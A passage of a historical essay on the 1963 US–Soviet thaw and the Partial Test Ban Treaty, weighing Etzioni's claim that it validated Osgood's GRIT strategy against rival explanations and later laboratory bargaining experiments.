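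Two moves at the United Nations followed within days of the speech, and Etzioni later listed both in his article "The Kennedy Experiment". On 11 June the Soviet Union abstained in the Security Council, which allowed the United Nations to send observers to Yemen, where Egypt and Saudi Arabia were backing opposite sides in a civil war. The United States then dropped the objection to the Hungarian delegation's credentials that it had maintained since Soviet troops crushed the Hungarian uprising of 1956. The dispute over Hungary had already been easing before the speech. The General Assembly had ended the mandate of its special representative on Hungary in December 1962, and Hungary had declared an amnesty for many prisoners of the uprising in March 1963.

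Etzioni also counted among the Soviet moves Khrushchev's statement of 15 June that the Soviet Union had stopped producing strategic bombers. The concession may have been smaller than it sounds, because Khrushchev had told the Supreme Soviet in January 1960 that missiles were replacing bombers, and that the country would cut bomber production and might end it. The United States had no agreed way to check the statement and made no matching announcement about its own bombers.

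Britain made its own pledge on 18 June not to be the first to resume atmospheric tests. Two days later, American and Soviet delegates in Geneva signed the memorandum that set up the hotline. During the Cuban crisis, messages between the two leaders had taken hours to arrive, and Kennedy had mentioned the planned link in his speech as a way to avoid "dangerous delays, misunderstandings, and misreadings". The line carried written messages by teleprinter and went into service on 30 August. It required little of either government, and neither had to trust the other to benefit from it. The agreement was negotiated from a proposal the United States had made in December 1962, so it followed the speech but was not a response to it.

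Soviet delegates in Geneva were still hostile in public. At about the time of the signing, they rejected a Mexican draft treaty to keep nuclear weapons out of orbit. Clemens and Griffiths give the date of the rejection as both 20 and 21 June. They found that through most of this period Soviet diplomats attacked the West in open sessions while their government moved towards agreement in private. Kennedy also sent mixed signals. On 26 June he told a crowd in West Berlin that anyone who thought the West could work with the Communists should come and see the city.

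### Khrushchev's offer and the Moscow talks

The first hints that a partial ban was possible came on the day of the American University speech. In Moscow, after a three-hour interview with Khrushchev, Wilson told reporters that the prospects were poor for a comprehensive ban but fairly good for a partial one. Around 14 June Khrushchev mentioned a partial ban to the Belgian statesman Paul-Henri Spaak, who passed this on to Washington and NATO.

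American officials were slow to take up the idea. At a planning meeting on 13 June, according to the August memorandum, Harriman was pessimistic about his mission, and the Defense Department wanted to pursue a pact against the spread of nuclear weapons. Llewellyn Thompson, a former ambassador to Moscow, raised the partial ban. The next day the senior committee on arms control decided to keep working for a comprehensive treaty. The Joint Chiefs of Staff dissented because they thought that the draft would stop American tests while leaving the Soviet Union able to hide small ones, and that seven inspections a year would not deter cheating.

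On 2 July, in East Berlin, Khrushchev offered to ban tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. He said that his government had made the same proposal before and that the West had blocked it, but Jacobson and Stein found no record of such an offer. Every earlier Soviet version had included an uninspected moratorium on underground tests, which Kennedy had vowed after 1961 never to accept again. Khrushchev now dropped that condition. In the same speech he called for a non-aggression pact between NATO and the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, and left it unclear whether the test ban depended on it. On 3 July Macmillan told the Commons that a partial ban "would still be an advance", and officials in Washington said that the United States would accept one.

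Kennedy kept tight control of the talks. Only six officials outside the White House could read the cables from Moscow, and he met them every evening to discuss progress. Khrushchev presided at the first session on 15 July. According to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* on the talks, he withdrew the two or three inspections he had accepted in December. Harriman and his British colleague, Lord Hailsham, replied that their governments would have preferred a comprehensive ban but would accept a ban in three environments, without inspection, as a first step. They kept pressing for a comprehensive ban for a few days. They had brought a seismologist, Frank Press, to discuss underground tests, but their hosts told them that every Soviet seismologist was out of town or busy.

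The negotiators then worked from the partial treaty that the West had put forward in August 1962 and Khrushchev had rejected. Four points took up most of their time:

- **Peaceful explosions.** The Western draft allowed nuclear explosions for purposes such as excavation. The Soviet side refused, arguing that it was already letting the West explode devices underground. Kennedy gave way, and in return the Western delegates made the treaty easier to amend, in the hope of adding such a clause later.
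- **Withdrawal.** Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister, argued that every sovereign state could leave a treaty anyway. The Western delegates insisted on a clause, because they thought that without one their own governments would feel more tightly bound than the Soviet one. They also wanted to name tests by other countries as grounds for leaving, which would have pointed at China. After two days they settled on "extraordinary events, related to the subject matter" of the treaty.
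- **France.** The Soviet side at first wanted France to be an original signatory, and then agreed that it could join later.
- **The non-aggression pact.** Harriman and Hailsham had no authority to negotiate one for their allies. The final communiqué promised only that the three governments would consult them.

The three delegations initialled the treaty on 25 July, according to Real Time 1960s' *Agreement Reached on Nuclear Test Ban*. They had reached agreement in ten days, after five years of stalled talks. The treaty left out inspections, which had been the main dispute in those years. Their foreign ministers signed it in Moscow on 5 August.

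### The treaty's terms and how each side could check them

In the treaty text, given in The American Presidency Project's *Joint Statement by the Heads of Delegations* (1963), each party agrees not to carry out any nuclear explosion in the atmosphere, in outer space or under water, and not to help anyone else do so. Underground explosions remain legal as long as they do not send radioactive debris beyond the country's own borders. The treaty has no time limit, but a party may leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events "have jeopardized the supreme interests of its country". The preamble commits the three governments to keep seeking an end to all tests.

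The treaty sets up no inspectors, control posts or international commission, because an explosion in any of the three environments is hard to hide. Wind carries radioactive particles from an explosion in the air across borders within days. Aircraft and ground stations outside the country can collect the particles, and chemists can work out what kind of device produced them. American aircraft discovered the first Soviet test this way in 1949. Sensors can also detect the pressure wave from a large explosion in the air, and underwater microphones can pick up an explosion in the sea from very far away. Outer space was the hardest to watch, and in mid-October 1963 the United States launched the first pair of satellites designed to detect explosions there.

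Rock contains the debris from an underground test, so it was still hard to tell such a test from an earthquake. The Soviet Union now refused all inspections, and the Senate was unlikely to approve a full ban without them. In May Senator Joseph Clark had counted at most 57 votes for a comprehensive treaty with seven inspections a year, ten short of the two-thirds that the Constitution requires. Dodd's resolution had instead proposed banning only the tests that the United States could already monitor from outside Soviet territory. By this time both governments faced powerful opposition to a full ban at home, from Soviet officials who did not want foreign inspectors in the country and from some American officials who wanted to keep testing.

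Because the treaty did not ban underground tests, it did much more for public health than for arms control. The National Security Archive judged that it even helped the superpowers develop weapons by making underground tests routine. The treaty also did not restrict the use of nuclear weapons in war, as Khrushchev publicly confirmed the day after it was initialled. The same day, he warned that the treaty "does not mean an end of the arms race", according to Real Time 1960s' *Khrushchev Sees Possible End to Cold War*.

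### The Senate vote

Kennedy sent the treaty to the Senate on 8 August. Edward Teller, a physicist who had helped create the hydrogen bomb, testified that the United States needed atmospheric tests to learn about the effects of nuclear weapons and to develop a missile defence. General Thomas Power, who commanded the American nuclear bombers and missiles, also opposed the treaty. Harold Brown, the Pentagon's research director, supported it, although he had run the weapons laboratory where Teller worked. Norris Bradbury, the director of the Los Alamos laboratory, said that a vigorous programme of underground tests would keep the risks small.

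The Joint Chiefs concluded that the treaty's military disadvantages were "not so serious as to render it unacceptable", but they attached conditions, which Kennedy accepted in a letter to the Senate's leaders on 11 September. The United States would keep testing underground "vigorously and diligently", stay ready to resume atmospheric tests at once if the Soviet Union cheated, improve its means of detection and maintain strong weapons laboratories. The Atomic Energy Commission had set off an underground explosion in Nevada on the day the Senate hearings opened. Two days after Kennedy's letter it set off two more, one with a reported force of about a megaton.

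Kennedy therefore promised to continue testing nuclear weapons underground to win support for the treaty at home. He also spoke to senators individually and helped organise a bipartisan citizens' committee. He told associates that he would gladly lose the next election for the sake of the treaty. On 24 September the Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19, fourteen more than it needed. Eleven Democrats and eight Republicans voted against.

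The Presidium of the Supreme Soviet ratified the treaty unanimously the next day, and Kennedy signed the American ratification on 7 October. Jacobson and Stein date the treaty's entry into force to 11 October, but the Office of the Historian gives 10 October, the day Kennedy proclaimed it in Washington. More than a hundred other countries signed. Kennedy and Macmillan had offered France help with its nuclear weapons if it joined, but President de Gaulle refused. China denounced the treaty and carried out its first nuclear test, in the atmosphere, on 16 October 1964.

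### The autumn at the United Nations and the wheat sale

Gromyko made the next Soviet move at the General Assembly on 19 September, when he accepted the ban on nuclear weapons in orbit that his delegation had rejected in June. He also said that both powers could keep a limited number of nuclear missiles until the end of general disarmament, which brought the Soviet plan closer to the Western one.

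Kennedy spoke to the Assembly the next day. He agreed to talks on weapons in orbit and proposed that the two countries explore the moon together instead of racing there. *How JFK Moved the World Towards Peace* (Sachs, 2013) described the speech as a practical programme of cooperation, much of which governments later carried out. The Soviet Union never took up the moon proposal, however, and in December Congress barred spending on a joint landing without congressional consent.

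The foreign ministers quickly settled the orbit question, agreeing in principle on 3 October. On 17 October the General Assembly adopted Resolution 1884 by acclamation. It endorsed the two governments' stated intention not to put nuclear weapons into orbit and asked all states to refrain from doing so. The resolution was a declaration with no means of verification. Neither power had nuclear weapons in orbit, so both were giving up an option they had not used. The Outer Space Treaty came in 1967, although Bunn wrote that the two sides had agreed on it in 1963.

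Kennedy announced the wheat sale at a press conference on 9 October. The Soviet harvest had been poor, and in September the Soviet Union had bought about 500 million dollars' worth of grain from Canada. Kennedy said that private American dealers could sell wheat to the Soviet Union for dollars or gold on ordinary commercial terms, with American ships carrying the grain. He estimated that a sale of four million tonnes would bring in about 250 million dollars. The sale was a real political concession, because many members of Congress objected to feeding an enemy. It helped both sides economically, since the United States was storing large surpluses.

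The two sides then argued over the cost of American shipping, and opponents in Congress tried to stop the government from guaranteeing credit for the sale. The first large contract came only in January 1964, and the Soviet Union bought less than half the amount that Kennedy had mentioned.

### Where the moves stalled

The comprehensive test ban made no further progress. In November the General Assembly asked the disarmament conference to keep working toward the aims in the treaty's preamble. Several non-aligned countries had wanted firmer instructions, including a commitment to inspection, but the American and Soviet delegations resisted. The Soviet Union gave no sign that it would renew its offer of inspections.

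The non-aggression pact had stalled even earlier. Khrushchev asked for one again on 26 July, and his diplomats kept pressing for it in Geneva in August, although the American delegate told them the conference was the wrong place for it. Khrushchev had also proposed freezing military budgets, reducing the forces in both parts of Germany and posting observers to guard against surprise attack. The Americans were interested in the observers, but the Soviets would accept them only together with some disarmament measures. The August session ended without an agreed list of topics.

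Relations then worsened for a time. In October and November, Soviet soldiers held up American convoys on the road to West Berlin. At the end of October, Soviet police arrested Frederick Barghoorn, a Yale professor visiting Moscow, on a charge of spying. They released him in mid-November after Kennedy protested. On 22 November, the day of Kennedy's assassination, a United Nations committee approved legal principles for outer space that the two governments had agreed on.

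Some conciliatory steps continued under Kennedy's successor, Lyndon Johnson. The Belfer Center article notes that Etzioni's account ends with Kennedy's death and so leaves them out. On 13 December Khrushchev announced a cut in the Soviet military budget and a possible reduction in the size of the army. In January 1964 Johnson announced that the United States would cut its production of enriched uranium by a quarter and close four reactors that made plutonium, the other main material for nuclear warheads. He invited the Soviet Union to do the same.

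On 20 April 1964, after private talks, Johnson and Khrushchev simultaneously announced further cuts, and Britain made a similar pledge. Johnson raised the planned reductions to 40 percent for enriched uranium and 20 percent for plutonium over four years. Khrushchev promised to stop building two large new plutonium reactors and to produce substantially less enriched uranium for weapons over several years. He called this approach "a policy of reciprocal example". According to Bunn, the governments had consulted each other informally before each step, but nobody negotiated the details or verified the cuts.

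By then the public talks were going badly again. When the disarmament conference reopened on 21 January, the Soviet delegates rejected American proposals to freeze the number of long-range missiles and bombers and to reduce bomber forces, and demanded the destruction of all bombers instead. They also refused to discuss a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons while NATO planned a shared nuclear fleet. On 1 March Gromyko publicly blamed the West for the lack of progress. The session ended on 28 April, eight days after the cuts in uranium and plutonium, with no agreement on any of these proposals.

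## Whether 1963 shows that the method works

Amitai Etzioni's 1967 article "The Kennedy Experiment", in the *Western Political Quarterly*, is the best-known argument that the 1963 sequence supports Osgood's idea. It treats the months from Kennedy's speech of 10 June to his assassination on 22 November as a partial test of a theory. The theory is that when one country makes a psychological gesture and the other answers it, the exchange lowers tension enough to make conflict less likely.

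Etzioni's evidence was the series of moves that followed the speech. The Soviet Union answered an American pledge with concessions, and both governments kept making new offers until the autumn. Hardly any of these moves changed the military balance. As Clinton St. Quarterly noted, neither side gave up anything that would rule out a later choice.

Etzioni did not count this against the theory. Like Osgood, he thought that much of the hostility came from how each side saw the other, and that adding or removing a few missiles would not change that. He reasoned that gestures that gave up little could improve the mood first, and that serious bargaining could follow once each government was willing to consider the other's proposals on their merits.

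Etzioni also explained why the process ran down by late autumn. The Kennedy administration, he wrote, felt that "the psychological mood in the West was getting out of hand", with people expecting more agreements than it wanted to make. Allies objected, West Germany most bitterly, and an election year was coming. Critics had warned that the Soviet Union would exploit American restraint, but in his account the trouble was that it responded too eagerly. It had begun to make offers of its own, so Washington had to reciprocate or spoil the atmosphere, and risked losing control of the pace.

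The Soviet offers were real, and the American side took up neither the budget freeze nor the limits on forces in Germany that Khrushchev proposed in July. But the Soviet side cooled too. Clemens and Griffiths find that Soviet propaganda on disarmament hardened from March to May 1963, was restrained from June to October, and stiffened from October to the following April. The stiffening began at about the time Soviet soldiers started holding up American convoys to Berlin. The exchange did not stop altogether, since there were cuts in warhead material in 1964.

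### The events against Osgood's ten rules

The 1963 initiatives are a test of Osgood's method only if the two governments did roughly what he advised. They followed some of his rules but not others.

| Osgood's rule | What happened in 1963 | Kept? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Keep the power to retaliate, and no more than deterrence requires | The United States kept its nuclear forces and went on enlarging them | First half only |
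| 2. Keep enough conventional forces, and start in calm regions | American troops stayed in Germany, and early moves concerned Yemen and Hungary's seat at the United Nations | Yes |
| 3. Match the risk of each step to the reply | The treaty was a larger step than the pledge, but the steps that followed it that autumn were smaller | Partly |
| 4. Vary the kind of step and the place | The moves covered tests, radio jamming, diplomacy, space and trade | Yes |
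| 5. Show sincere intent and avoid threats | Kennedy gave a combative speech in West Berlin, and officials secretly prepared new tests | Partly |
| 6. Announce steps ahead as part of a declared policy | Kennedy declared a new attitude, but his pledge took effect at once and he listed no later steps | Partly |
| 7. Invite a reply without dictating it | The pledge held only while other states also refrained from atmospheric tests | Partly |
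| 8. Carry out every step on schedule | The United States kept its pledge, but no schedule existed | As far as it applied |
| 9. Continue without a reply | Soviet replies came within days, so Kennedy never had to persist alone | Untested |
| 10. Choose steps that are clear and easy to check | Other countries could detect most atmospheric tests, but could not confirm the halt in bomber production | Partly |

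The fifth rule came closest to being seriously broken. Nine days after Kennedy's speech, according to the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Decisions, June 19* (1963), officials agreed that preparations for atmospheric tests overseas could continue quietly through July, and that a naval airport programme was "an adequate cover story" for the work on Johnston Island, a test site in the Pacific. Two days later Glenn Seaborg, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the tests, recorded in his *Office Diary* (1963) a meeting about the explosions proposed for an atmospheric series in 1964.

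None of this broke the pledge, because Kennedy had promised only not to resume testing first. Osgood also wanted initiators to take precautions of this sort. The concealment is harder to defend. Kennedy had complained in 1962 that the Soviet Union had secretly prepared its tests while negotiating. If Soviet intelligence had discovered the work on Johnston Island, it would have had good reason to call the pledge a trick.

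The tenth rule nearly failed too, even though Kennedy had chosen one of the easiest promises to check. In *Message from President Kennedy to Macmillan, June 21* (1963), Kennedy reported a second suspicious event near the Soviet test site at Semipalatinsk. He thought it increasingly probable that Khrushchev had ordered small atmospheric tests, and he feared that leaks would force him to say so publicly.

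Kennedy's advisers had suggested two responses. The United States could issue a mild statement treating the apparent small Soviet tests as roughly equivalent to its own underground ones, or it could privately offer to suspend underground tests temporarily if Khrushchev postponed his. Kennedy disliked the first because it seemed to approve of atmospheric testing, and the second because it resembled the moratorium that had collapsed in 1961. The treaty talks went ahead, and the list of Soviet tests that Russia published in the 1990s has none for 1963. A false alarm eleven days after the speech could have ended the process before the Soviet Union had made its main concession.

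The third rule is central to Osgood's method, but it has the least evidence. Nobody in Washington seems to have based the size of a step on the size of the last Soviet reply. The treaty came out of a negotiation, and the smaller steps that autumn came from a United Nations committee, a bad Soviet harvest and a president's speech. At most, then, the events of 1963 test a looser idea than Osgood's, that a public friendly act can start an exchange of friendly acts.

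### Whether Kennedy had Osgood's idea in mind

Matthew Bunn wrote in the Belfer Center article that Kennedy was familiar with Osgood's book, and Bidgood describes GRIT in the abstract as an approach Kennedy used, but the archival evidence is thin. Bidgood found two entries for the book in the guide to Kennedy's papers, one of which records that Harvey Sanford of Ann Arbor, Michigan, had sent it. A copy reached the White House, but the entries do not show that Kennedy or anyone close to him read it.

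McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, said in the 1980s that he had not heard of GRIT until quite recently and that Kennedy had planned no initiatives beyond the American University speech, according to Clinton St. Quarterly. Bundy was recalling events from more than twenty years earlier, and another adviser could have known of Osgood, who had lectured at Harvard and published widely. Still, a deliberate campaign of graduated steps would have passed through Bundy's office.

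Theodore Sorensen, who drafted the speech, recorded a more ordinary motive. He wrote that Kennedy valued Norman Cousins's suggestion to set out a peaceful policy before a meeting of the Soviet party's Central Committee, because any attacks on the United States that followed would then sound "hollow and hypocritical" abroad.

Soviet leaders could have responded to the speech whether or not its author had read Osgood, so his not having read Osgood would not disprove the theory, but it does remove one kind of support. The Soviet replies would be stronger evidence if Kennedy had followed a plan and predicted them than they are when scholars fit the theory to the events afterwards.

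### Other reasons why relations improved

The Cuban missile crisis is the most obvious alternative cause. Wenger and Suri (2000), in *The Nuclear Revolution, Social Dissent, and the Evolution of Détente*, argue that both leaders realised during the crisis that they had almost lost control of events. In January 1963 Kennedy told his National Security Council that if Soviet leaders had had only an hour or two to act, their response would have been "spasmodic" and might have led to nuclear war. Both men therefore already had a reason to want an agreement months before the speech.

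But a scare does not always make rivals more conciliatory. Wenger and Suri regard the Berlin crisis of 1961 as the most dangerous confrontation of the Cold War, yet it was followed by another year of weapons building and the missiles in Cuba. Relations did not improve steadily after Cuba either, since Soviet propaganda grew harsher in the spring of 1963. The Cuban crisis helps explain why the two leaders wanted a settlement, but not why the Soviet tone changed in June.

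The private letters between the leaders challenge Etzioni more directly, because they came before the speech and produced the Moscow talks, which the speech only announced. The Top Secret memorandum of August 1963, published by the Office of the Historian, attributes the decision to negotiate to Kennedy's private exchanges with Khrushchev and Macmillan. By the end of April, Khrushchev had agreed to receive an envoy.

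Khrushchev had agreed to receive an envoy, but the two sides were still far from agreeing on a treaty. In May Kennedy told Khrushchev that he found little encouragement in the gaps between their positions. Khrushchev gave up his demand for a moratorium on underground tests only on 2 July, three weeks after the speech. A defender of Etzioni can therefore argue that the letters produced the meeting but the speech produced the concession. But on the day of the speech, Khrushchev's visitor Harold Wilson was already telling reporters that a partial ban had fairly good prospects, which leaves very little time for Kennedy's words to have changed Soviet policy.

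The August memorandum also describes a private proposal that could have mattered more than the speech. Llewellyn Thompson and the secretary of state, Dean Rusk, had evidently discussed a partial ban with the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin. They told him that the United States was ahead in tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons and that a ban on atmospheric tests would let the Soviet Union catch up. They also had in mind a tacit understanding that the United States would hold back from underground tests unless it decided the Soviet Union was conducting too many.

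The memorandum's author had one record that Thompson had already told the Soviet side this and another only that he could tell them. If Dobrynin did carry such an assurance home, Khrushchev's offer of 2 July was partly a reply to a secret bargain, which the Americans then broke by promising the Senate vigorous underground testing. The author thought Soviet leaders must have seen those promises as "a low blow".

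The quarrel between the Soviet Union and China gave Khrushchev another reason to sign. The American journalist I. F. Stone pointed out in The New York Review of Books (1970) that a Chinese delegation began talks in Moscow on 5 July, ten days before the test-ban talks. The day before the test-ban talks began, the Soviet party published an open letter attacking Chinese policy on war and peace. Averell Harriman reported from Moscow on 18 July, in a telegram published by the Office of the Historian, that Khrushchev meant to collect as many signatures as possible and leave China isolated as the one country that refused.

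This explains Khrushchev's interest in a treaty with many signatories better than Etzioni's theory does, but it is less useful for explaining the timing. Chinese leaders had been accusing him for years of being soft on the West, and Wenger and Suri see that criticism behind a rude message he sent in April 1963, complaining that the United States treated his country as a second-class power. The quarrel with China could push him towards the Americans or away from them, so something else must have affected which way he went.

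Economic pressure has a similar difficulty as an explanation. Stone quoted Roger Hilsman, a State Department official under Kennedy, who argued that the Soviet Union could not pay at once for its weapons, its space programme, foreign aid and the goods its citizens wanted. Khrushchev's proposal to freeze military budgets and his purchases of grain are consistent with this. But Hilsman argued that the same problems had also led Khrushchev to put missiles in Cuba, as a cheap way to make up for his weakness. The shortage of money gave Khrushchev a motive to change something, and American behaviour may have influenced whether he tried another gamble or an agreement.

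Wenger and Suri put more weight on Germany. In their account, each side gave the other what it most wanted in Europe. Khrushchev accepted the division of Europe and stopped threatening the Western position in Berlin, while Kennedy affirmed that West Germany would have no nuclear weapons of its own and would stay in NATO under close American supervision. The bargain was taking shape before the speech, since Khrushchev told Harriman on 26 April that Berlin was no longer a source of trouble. If this reading is right, the summer's gestures were the visible part of a settlement based on both sides' interests.

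The settlement was incomplete. Khrushchev still listed a German peace treaty among the subjects he wanted to cover in July, according to the U.S. State Department's *Telegram 154 from Moscow, July 16*, and Soviet troops were obstructing the road to Berlin again by October. Stone quotes Kennedy telling his negotiators that he would draw on the goodwill from his German visit if it was worthwhile, but did not want to make the Germans suspicious for nothing. Two governments with a firm understanding about Germany might not have needed a test ban to calm relations, but they would have needed some way to assure each other that the understanding held, and public gestures could have done that.

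Kennedy's pledge also gave up little, since the United States had no atmospheric test series ready. The tests of 1962 had been less valuable than their supporters hoped. Carl Kaysen, on Kennedy's National Security Council staff, told him that they were unlikely to change the strategic balance. On this view, the two powers stopped testing in the air because neither urgently needed to continue, and the speech made the pause look principled.

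Osgood wanted first steps to involve little sacrifice, so a pledge that gave up little is consistent with his method, but it makes the Soviet response harder to interpret. American officials expected a new Soviet test series that did not come, and the pledge may have helped to prevent it. However, their forecast was a guess, and they were wrong about Semipalatinsk a few days later.

Most of these explanations concern why the two leaders wanted better relations, while Osgood's method concerns how one side can begin to improve them, so the two are compatible. The letters and the private talks with Dobrynin, however, suggest a different beginning, in which the leaders bargained privately and made their public gestures once they had reason to expect a good response.

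### Stone's charge against the treaty

Stone accepted that the treaty had eased relations but thought this mattered little. He argued that the arms race "merely moved underground" and that the treaty opened a period of fiercer competition. Clinton St. Quarterly printed a similar view alongside its essay on peace initiatives. The unnamed writer said the treaty's ultimate effect was "the legitimization of the testing".

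On 3 April 1970 the Atomic Energy Commission told Stone by telephone that it had counted 98 American tests from 1945 until the treaty and 210 since. It counted 126 Soviet tests before the treaty and only three since, along with 35 "seismic signals" from Soviet test areas that it declined to call tests. Stone warned that these numbers left out tests the commission had not announced. A Swedish research institute was reporting about twice as many Soviet tests as the commission did.

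The figure of 98 is far too low. The full list that the American government later declassified includes about 300 tests by the end of 1962, fewer than 100 of them underground, and about 275 from 1964 to 1969, all underground. Stone was wrong that the country had carried out more than twice as many tests since the treaty as in all the years before it, but he was right that testing continued at a high rate. The United States averaged about 46 tests a year from 1964 to 1969, roughly twice the rate of 1951 to 1958, though about half the number in 1962.

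The laboratories also learned to do underground much of the work that had once required atmospheric tests. Stone singled out two results: warheads for missile defence, and missiles that carry several warheads, each aimed at a different target. Scientists would presumably have pursued both without a treaty, and might have succeeded sooner with atmospheric tests.

Robert McNamara, the secretary of defence, told senators in August 1963 that the United States had more than 500 missiles and would have over 1,700 by 1966. The Institute for Strategic Studies credited the Soviet Union with at least 75 intercontinental missiles early that year. The treaty clearly did not slow the American programme, but it did not cause the expansion either, since by Stone's own account the administration had set the target in the autumn of 1961.

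He is more persuasive about how officials sold the treaty. McNamara told the Senate that limiting Soviet tests to underground sites, where the United States had more experience, would "prolong the duration of our technological superiority". When a senator asked whether the treaty would at least hold the military budget steady, McNamara said it should have no important influence on the budget. Air Force General Curtis LeMay expected the treaty to increase it. Anyone in Moscow who read this testimony would have learned that the American government regarded the treaty as a way to stay ahead.

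Stone concluded that the West took what Khrushchev offered and gave nothing in return, and that this disappointment helped his rivals remove him in October 1964. On this reading, Khrushchev was the one making conciliatory moves that summer. Stone presented the link to Khrushchev's fall as his own belief, without documents from inside the Soviet leadership. "Nothing" is also too strong, since the West gave up its demand for inspections, its clause on peaceful explosions and its own right to test in the air. But Washington turned down or ignored most of what Khrushchev asked for beyond the test ban, including the non-aggression pact, the budget freeze and the limits on troops in Germany.

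Stone and Etzioni were measuring different things. The treaty could improve the mood between the governments while both kept building weapons, and this is largely what happened. Osgood also expected small steps to lead to arms reductions, but apart from the limited cuts in uranium and plutonium production in 1964, they did not.

Stone also explained why public pressure faded. Parents had feared radioactive strontium in their children's milk, and the treaty removed that fear by ending the atmospheric tests. People found it much harder to stay alarmed about a nuclear war that might never come. A first step that satisfies the public can therefore weaken the demand for further steps.

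### What one case can settle

A simple calculation shows how much the crowd of other causes matters. Suppose someone begins with even odds on whether announced small steps ease tension between rivals. If they do, suppose that a thaw like that of 1963 had a 60 percent chance of following the speech. If they do not, suppose that Cuba, China, Germany and the rest would have produced the thaw anyway with a chance of 40 percent. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives:

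0.5 × 0.6 / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.6

Suppose someone is 50 percent confident that the method works. They think a thaw in 1963 was 60 percent likely if it works and 40 percent likely if it doesn't, because other causes were also pushing toward one. Seeing the thaw should raise their confidence only to 60 percent. If those other causes had been missing, and the chance of a thaw without a working method had been 10 percent, their confidence should have risen to about 86 percent. These figures are invented, but any reasonable ones give a similar result, because the thaw is weaker evidence for the method when other causes explain it well.

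The events of 1963 rule out the most sweeping objection of the early 1960s, that a Communist government would always treat restraint as weakness, because the Soviet Union did not do so that summer. But a rival that planned to exploit American restraint later would have behaved in much the same way, so the events do not show what kind of rival the Soviet Union was.

Evidence from inside the Soviet leadership could narrow the dispute considerably. If Khrushchev had decided to accept a partial ban before 10 June, the speech at most made that decision easier to carry out. If he decided after reading the speech and cited it to his colleagues as a reason, Etzioni's case would be much stronger. Khrushchev's praise for the speech does not settle this, because he was about to conclude a treaty with Kennedy and had good reason to flatter him.

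The choice of case also favours the method, since theorists chose to study 1963 because it went well. A fair test would also have to count the Soviet test halt of 1958, which collapsed in 1961, and the offers that nobody answered. From the late 1960s onwards, researchers tried to construct such a test using laboratory games and long records of diplomatic acts.

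## Laboratory experiments and counts of diplomatic acts, 1968–1990

Too many things changed at once in 1963 for anyone to isolate the effect of Kennedy's speech, but in a laboratory a psychologist can fix one side's behavior and watch how the other responds. From the late 1960s, researchers had students play simplified arms races, some against an opponent that followed Osgood's advice.

Most of these experiments used the prisoner's dilemma. The two players move at the same time, see the result, collect points or a little money, and play again, often for 30 rounds or more. In many of the experiments, students believed they were playing another student, but the experimenter had set the opponent's moves in advance so that everyone in a group faced the same behaviour.

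### Missiles on paper

In the usual game a player can only cooperate fully or defect fully. In 1965 Pilisuk, Potter and colleagues, in *War Hawks and Peace Doves*, gave 64 pairs of male students a version with steps in between, so that a player could disarm a little and see what happened. Pairs tended to settle near one extreme, either as "doves" who disarmed together or as "hawks" who both stayed armed, like the two governments Osgood was writing about.

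Marc Pilisuk and Paul Skolnick built on this game to test Osgood's proposal directly in *Inducing Trust* (1968). Some students played each other, and others faced a programmed opponent that either matched the student's last level of armament or disarmed slightly more than the student had. Some players could announce their intentions before they moved. Students disarmed more against either program than against each other. The conciliatory program was most effective when it truthfully announced its moves in advance.

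Matching alone did well, so the experiment only partly supported Osgood's claim that one side should do more than reciprocate. Pilisuk (1984), in *Experimenting with the Arms Race*, found the same in a more complicated game, where both the matching and the conciliatory opponent were "markedly effective". Players could ask to inspect each other's weapons before the round was scored, refuse an inspection, or end the game with a surprise attack. Students used the inspections partly to deceive. Some attacked first out of fear, even when an attack had almost no chance of succeeding.

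The surprise attacks fit Osgood's view that frightened people choose badly. The deceptive use of inspection in Pilisuk's game is harder to reconcile with Osgood's hope that small steps would gradually make inspection acceptable.

### Announcement, retaliation and persistence

The psychologist Svenn Lindskold and his colleagues carried out the longest series of tests of GRIT, trying to find out which parts of the method made it effective.

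*Retaliation level as a foundation for subsequent conciliation* (Lindskold, Bennett and Wayner, 1976) tested whether proportionate retaliation, which Osgood's rules allow, helps later conciliation. Sixty women played a modified prisoner's dilemma against a simulated opponent. Each player began by threatening the opponent with a ten-point penalty if it did not cooperate. When she carried out the threat, the opponent took 0, 5, 10 or 20 points from her in return. The opponent then switched to sending a series of honest promises to cooperate.

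Women who had lost 10 points in reply, equal to the penalty they imposed, cooperated more in the first block of promises than those who had lost 5 or 20. The difference then faded. The experimenters thought it faded because the opponent kept its promises even when players exploited them, so players learned that they could defect without being punished. This agrees with Osgood's third rule, which makes the next step depend on the other side's reply.

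An opponent that had not retaliated at all did not do significantly worse than one that had retaliated equally. With about 15 women in each condition, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference. Still, the result does not clearly support the idea that a government must show that it can retaliate before its friendly acts will have an effect.

Governments make decisions in groups, and groups may be more suspicious than individuals. Lindskold and Michael Collins therefore compared 32 groups with 32 individuals in an experiment published in 1978. Each played 30 rounds against a simulated opponent that used one of four strategies. GRIT drew more cooperation than the other strategies, and it worked on groups as well as on individuals. But if the experimenters divided the players evenly, only eight groups and eight individuals faced each strategy, too few to estimate precisely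 how much better GRIT was.

A further question was whether GRIT works only on people who already want to cooperate. Lindskold, Walters and Koutsourais (1983), in *Cooperators, Competitors, and Response to GRIT*, sorted 87 people into cooperators and competitors and had them play 30 rounds:

| Rounds | What the simulated opponent did |
|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | Cooperated half the time |
| 11 to 20 | Followed GRIT, tit for tat (copying the player's last move) or full cooperation |
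| 21 to 30 | Cooperated every time, for all players |

Only GRIT led players to cooperate in the middle rounds, and it worked on competitors too. This is the most favourable result for Osgood in the series. Full cooperation did not work, and a player might well read it as permission to exploit. Tit for tat did not work either, perhaps because ten rounds were too few for players to notice that the opponent was copying them.

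In the last ten rounds, when the opponent cooperated unconditionally, cooperators cooperated somewhat more than competitors did. Competitors also thought people in general were more competitive and less truthful than cooperators did. Osgood's advice to keep every public promise is aimed at people who expect this of others.

The result for competitors conflicts with a 1975 experiment by Kuhlman and Marshello, described in *Influence Strategies*, a background paper that Pruitt, Crocker and Hanes wrote for the US National Academy of Sciences. Kuhlman and Marshello divided players into three types. Tit for tat worked best on individualists, who only wanted a high score for themselves. Cooperators responded better to full cooperation, since copying their occasional lapses was an overreaction. Competitors, who wanted to beat the other player, did not respond to tit for tat.

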